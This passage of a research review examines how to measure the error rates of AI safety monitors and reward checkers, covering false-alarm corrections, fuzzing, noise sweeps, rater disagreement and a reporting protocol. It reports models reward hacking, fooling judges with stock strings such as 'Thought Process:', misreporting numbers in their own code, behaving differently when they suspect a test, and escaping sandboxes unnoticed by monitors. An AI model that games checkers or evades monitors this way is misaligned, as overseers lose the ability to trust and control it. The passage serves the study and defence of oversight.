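These calculations assume independent errors, but Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures when it judged eight answers to the same question. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such verdicts are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent ones.

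A confidence interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the test cases resemble real ones. Developers usually have few real attacks to test with, so they have models write attacks. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

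### Correcting a measured danger rate

Developers often want to know how many of an agent's actions are dangerous, but a monitor only tells them how many it flagged. If the true danger rate is *b*, the detection rate *D* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of flagged actions is

*q* = *bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys for errors in the test:

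*b* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

The denominator is Youden's J, and the formula has the same form as the reward correction used in training. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of actions and catches 80% of dangerous ones. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, about 1.3% of actions are dangerous. At 2.9%, only about 0.1% are. At 3.5%, the result is negative, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

When danger is rare, the estimate therefore depends heavily on how precisely the false-alarm rate is measured. If the 2% came from 20 false alarms in 1,000 safe actions, its interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the true danger rate could be from zero to 2.2%. With 200 false alarms in 10,000 safe actions, the range for the danger rate narrows to 0.9% to 1.6%. Errors in the detection rate matter less. If the monitor caught 60% of dangerous actions instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

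The false-alarm rate must also be measured on traffic similar to the traffic being monitored. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. If the share of security questions among harmless prompts doubled from 10% to 20%, the probe's overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%. A developer who didn't notice the change in traffic would mistake this rise for an increase in danger.

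AISI took a simpler approach when it used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. It repeatedly adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, estimated the miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand, and treated the final counts as lower bounds. A count is a lower bound only if the remaining false alarms don't outnumber the misses. The cases that people find by hand may also be the easiest for a monitor to find, which would make the estimated miss rate too low.

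### What a noise sweep can show

Researchers can't tell from an oracle's error rates alone how much the errors harm learning, but they can measure the harm with a *noise sweep*. They add errors at several known rates, train an agent at each rate and record how much performance it loses. Gallego did this with false alarms.

The added errors come on top of those the oracle already makes. If researchers randomly flip a fraction *f* of its verdicts, J is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. A checker with a J of 0.6 would drop to 0.36 after 20% flips, the same as a perfect checker after 32% flips. Two sweeps labelled "20% noise" may therefore test oracles of quite different quality.

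A sweep can also miss damage outside the task used for training. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected noise lowered a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

The main weakness of most sweeps is that they add errors at random, so a policy can't learn to cause them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one checker accepted any answer containing a certain programming word. A sweep with random errors would have given the designer of such a checker false confidence.

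Researchers can plant patterned errors instead, but then the length of training matters more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A run of 50 steps would have made all eight look harmless. Planted errors also test only the weaknesses that researchers anticipated.

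### Searching for blind spots before training

*Fuzzing* is a standard way to test software by feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs and seeing which ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to reward checkers. Ray's system alters answers so that it knows in advance whether each result is correct, for example by mentioning the right number in passing and then stating a different final answer. It gives each altered answer to the checker under test and to a stricter reference checker. Wrong answers that only the first checker accepts show where it needs fixing.

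Ray's highest miss rates come from checkers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured commands that an agent sends to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers. Since Ray chose both the bugs and the kinds of wrong answer, these rates don't indicate how often ordinary checkers make mistakes.

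The tests of existing open-source checkers are more informative.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Inputs it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| A checker built on SymPy, an algebra program | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema, for tool calls | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

All ten of math-verify's misses were answers that mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. They count as errors only if the developer requires that mark. Ray presents the SymPy checker as a trade-off because it accepts fewer answers overall, but the only additional answers it rejected were these ten. Any additional false alarms would have to appear on other inputs. The last column shows that the jsonschema program couldn't read a single input, so its seemingly perfect miss rate doesn't measure how well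 it judges tool calls.

Fuzzing can also show which repairs are worth making. The buggy mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

To test whether reward alone would lead a learner to such bugs, Ray ran a simple search that kept and altered high-scoring answer templates. With the buggy mathematics checker, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. Ray didn't train a language model, and the templates already included answers that would fool the checker, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a real policy would find such answers.

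Researchers can test a language model judge by searching for text that fools it, since it has no code to inspect for bugs. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15% of the time. Another search found strings that fooled the judge more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Strings more like those a policy might add to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5 to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time.

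A search of this kind can find a blind spot but doesn't show whether a policy will reach it. Sampling the policy's own answers helps predict this. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where weak unit tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these misses.

### Measuring the oracle again after training

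An error rate measured before training may no longer hold at the end, as happened with Wong and colleagues' monitors.

Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that had no answer key. Its miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi compared different models instead of following one through training, so the result only suggests what may happen in training.

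A policy trained on medical questions provides more direct evidence. A judge gave each answer credit for the criteria it thought the answer met. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't really meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. But this share can grow even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because a policy that already meets most of the easy criteria has fewer genuine improvements left to make. Finding out whether the weak judge's error rates changed requires measuring its misses and false alarms directly, both when the share was 39% and when it was 65%.

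To estimate an oracle's detection rate, a developer has to examine some of the actions it passed as well as some it flagged. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 actions. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged actions and find that 120 are dangerous, which implies about 300 among all 500. They also check 500 of the 9,500 passed actions and find 5 dangerous ones, which implies about 95 misses. The estimated detection rate is 300 out of 395, or 76%.

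The 5 in 500 is a rough estimate, though, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%. That range corresponds to about 40 to 220 misses and a detection rate between 58% and 88%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the passed actions, although nearly all of the ones they read will be safe.

### When the reference is wrong

All these methods compare the oracle with a reference verdict that is assumed to be correct. If danger is rare, even a few wrong reference labels can make the comparison misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the monitor is perfect, and the reference mislabels 1% of the safe actions and 1% of the dangerous ones. The reference then labels 99 safe actions as dangerous and one dangerous action as safe. Of the 198 actions it labels dangerous, the monitor flags only the 99 that are truly dangerous, so the monitor appears to miss half of the dangerous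 actions.

The reference label can also measure the wrong thing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models to write programs that pass at least one test but not all. A monitor read each model's written reasoning and predicted whether the model was pursuing the stated task or something else. The reference label was "hacking" if the program passed some of the tests and "not hacking" otherwise.

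At first, the monitor caught only 18% of hacks on average across three tasks, because the models' reasoning was mostly about the stated task. Yan and Hewitt then trained the models to state what the reward favoured, and the detection rate rose to 85%. In the programming task, one model wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". But such a model sometimes went too far and wrote a program that failed every test. The reference label for this was "not hacking", so when a monitor correctly identified the model's intention, its detection was counted as a false alarm.

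The effect was large for Nvidia's Nemotron model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.97 at telling whether training had used the faulty reward, but only 0.15 when Yan and Hewitt used the label based on test results. The scores imply that the monitor flagged more than 90% of this model's supposedly honest programs.

Other false alarms in the study were real mistakes by the monitor. In a task where the model compared two equally good answers, the correct reward favoured a tie. Models trained to describe this reward wrote that they should aim for a tie whatever the quality of the answers. The monitor flagged them, although they were doing what the designers wanted. Attributing every apparent false alarm to an error in the reference would have hidden these mistakes.

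The oracle's job determines whether its labels should depend on intention or outcome. A gate that protects a database should detect whether a command will do damage, while a developer who wants to know what a model learned in training should also count failed attempts.

A person checking the oracle's verdicts can also be wrong. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. On a quick reading, the graders seemed to have accused an honest model. A closer look showed that the graders were right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

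### Estimating errors from disagreement

If no reliable reference exists, several raters' disagreements can still reveal how often each of them errs. The Dawid–Skene model, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues used to find an agent's blind spots, gives every rater a separate detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, and assumes that the raters err independently once the true label is fixed. With base rate *b*, the odds that an action is dangerous are

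*b* / (1 − *b*) × (*D* / *F* for each rater who flagged it) × ((1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*) for each rater who passed it)

Suppose three raters, who err independently, each catch 80% of dangerous actions and flag 10% of safe ones, and exactly two of them flag an action. If 10% of all actions are dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is 61%. If only 1% are, the chance is 13%, so a majority vote to call it dangerous would usually be wrong.

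The algorithm has to estimate these rates together with the true labels. This can work with as few as three raters. Their verdicts on an action can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (two error rates per rater and the base rate). Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. The developer also has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance, since swapping "dangerous" and "safe" in the estimated labels, and changing the error rates to match, would fit the verdicts equally well.

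The method fails when raters share a weakness. If the same persuasive answer fools all three, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. Three raters who always gave the same verdict would appear to make no errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Methods that try to allow for shared errors have had mixed results. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real judges and independent ones. A safer check is to include some cases whose true labels come from a different kind of evidence, such as running the command in a container.

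### Tests that the model recognizes

An agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, and then even a perfect reference measures the wrong behaviour. AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

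A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does, so a more relevant figure is how often this awareness is linked to a specific choice. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations during its automated audits and found such a link in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour better or worse. Without those estimates, the audits provide little evidence about behaviour outside tests. If 1% of all the transcripts showed misconduct, the rate for a model that suspected nothing could in principle be as high as 44%.

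One way to estimate the effect is to change only what the model is told. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results tentative, and the environment was an obvious trap, so the models may have treated it as a test even without the line.

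A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort an oracle's measured error rates. If the model avoids most misconduct during tests, there are few dangerous actions for measuring misses, and those few may not resemble the ones it would take elsewhere.

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs.

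The 45% score depends on both how often the model escapes and how often its escapes go unnoticed, so it is not the monitor's miss rate. A model that escapes in 50% of its attempts and goes unnoticed in 90% of those escapes gets the same score as one that escapes in 90% of its attempts and goes unnoticed in 50% of those escapes. The rise could therefore come from more skilful agents, a less effective monitor or both. Escapes that needed the most complicated actions almost always set off the alarm.

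### A protocol for reporting results

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the errors. They propose that future work report the following.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its version and settings, how much of the output it can read, and which separate checker graded the final results |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors follow a pattern; results of attempts to fool the checker; how often it gives no valid verdict |
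| Training | A trusted reward alongside the one used in training; the final model as well as the best one; variation between runs; success within several attempts as well as on the first |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone; test problems newer than the model; results for each problem |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward itself is right, checked against true answers |
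| Data | Audited answer keys, and the verdicts and code |

Several items address specific failures. Of 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the training data of some Qwen models probably included a common test. Results for each problem matter because an average can hide losses. In one experiment with self-generated rewards, three models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

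The protocol is for automatic checkers used in training and would need additions to cover a danger signal in deployment. It doesn't include the base rate in real use, which is needed to work out how many alarms will be false. It omits a human reviewer's time, workload and chance of growing careless, and whether the model recognized the test. Gupta and Joshi also found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with faulty checkers, so the protocol hasn't yet been tried where an error at one step may cause harm many steps later.

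It also covers only the answers a checker receives. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, 44% of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier, so measuring the classifier's verdicts would not have found them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test six claims about the monitors used there. They begin with the claim that monitors cover every setting in which the company runs its own agents, and then ask whether the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue.
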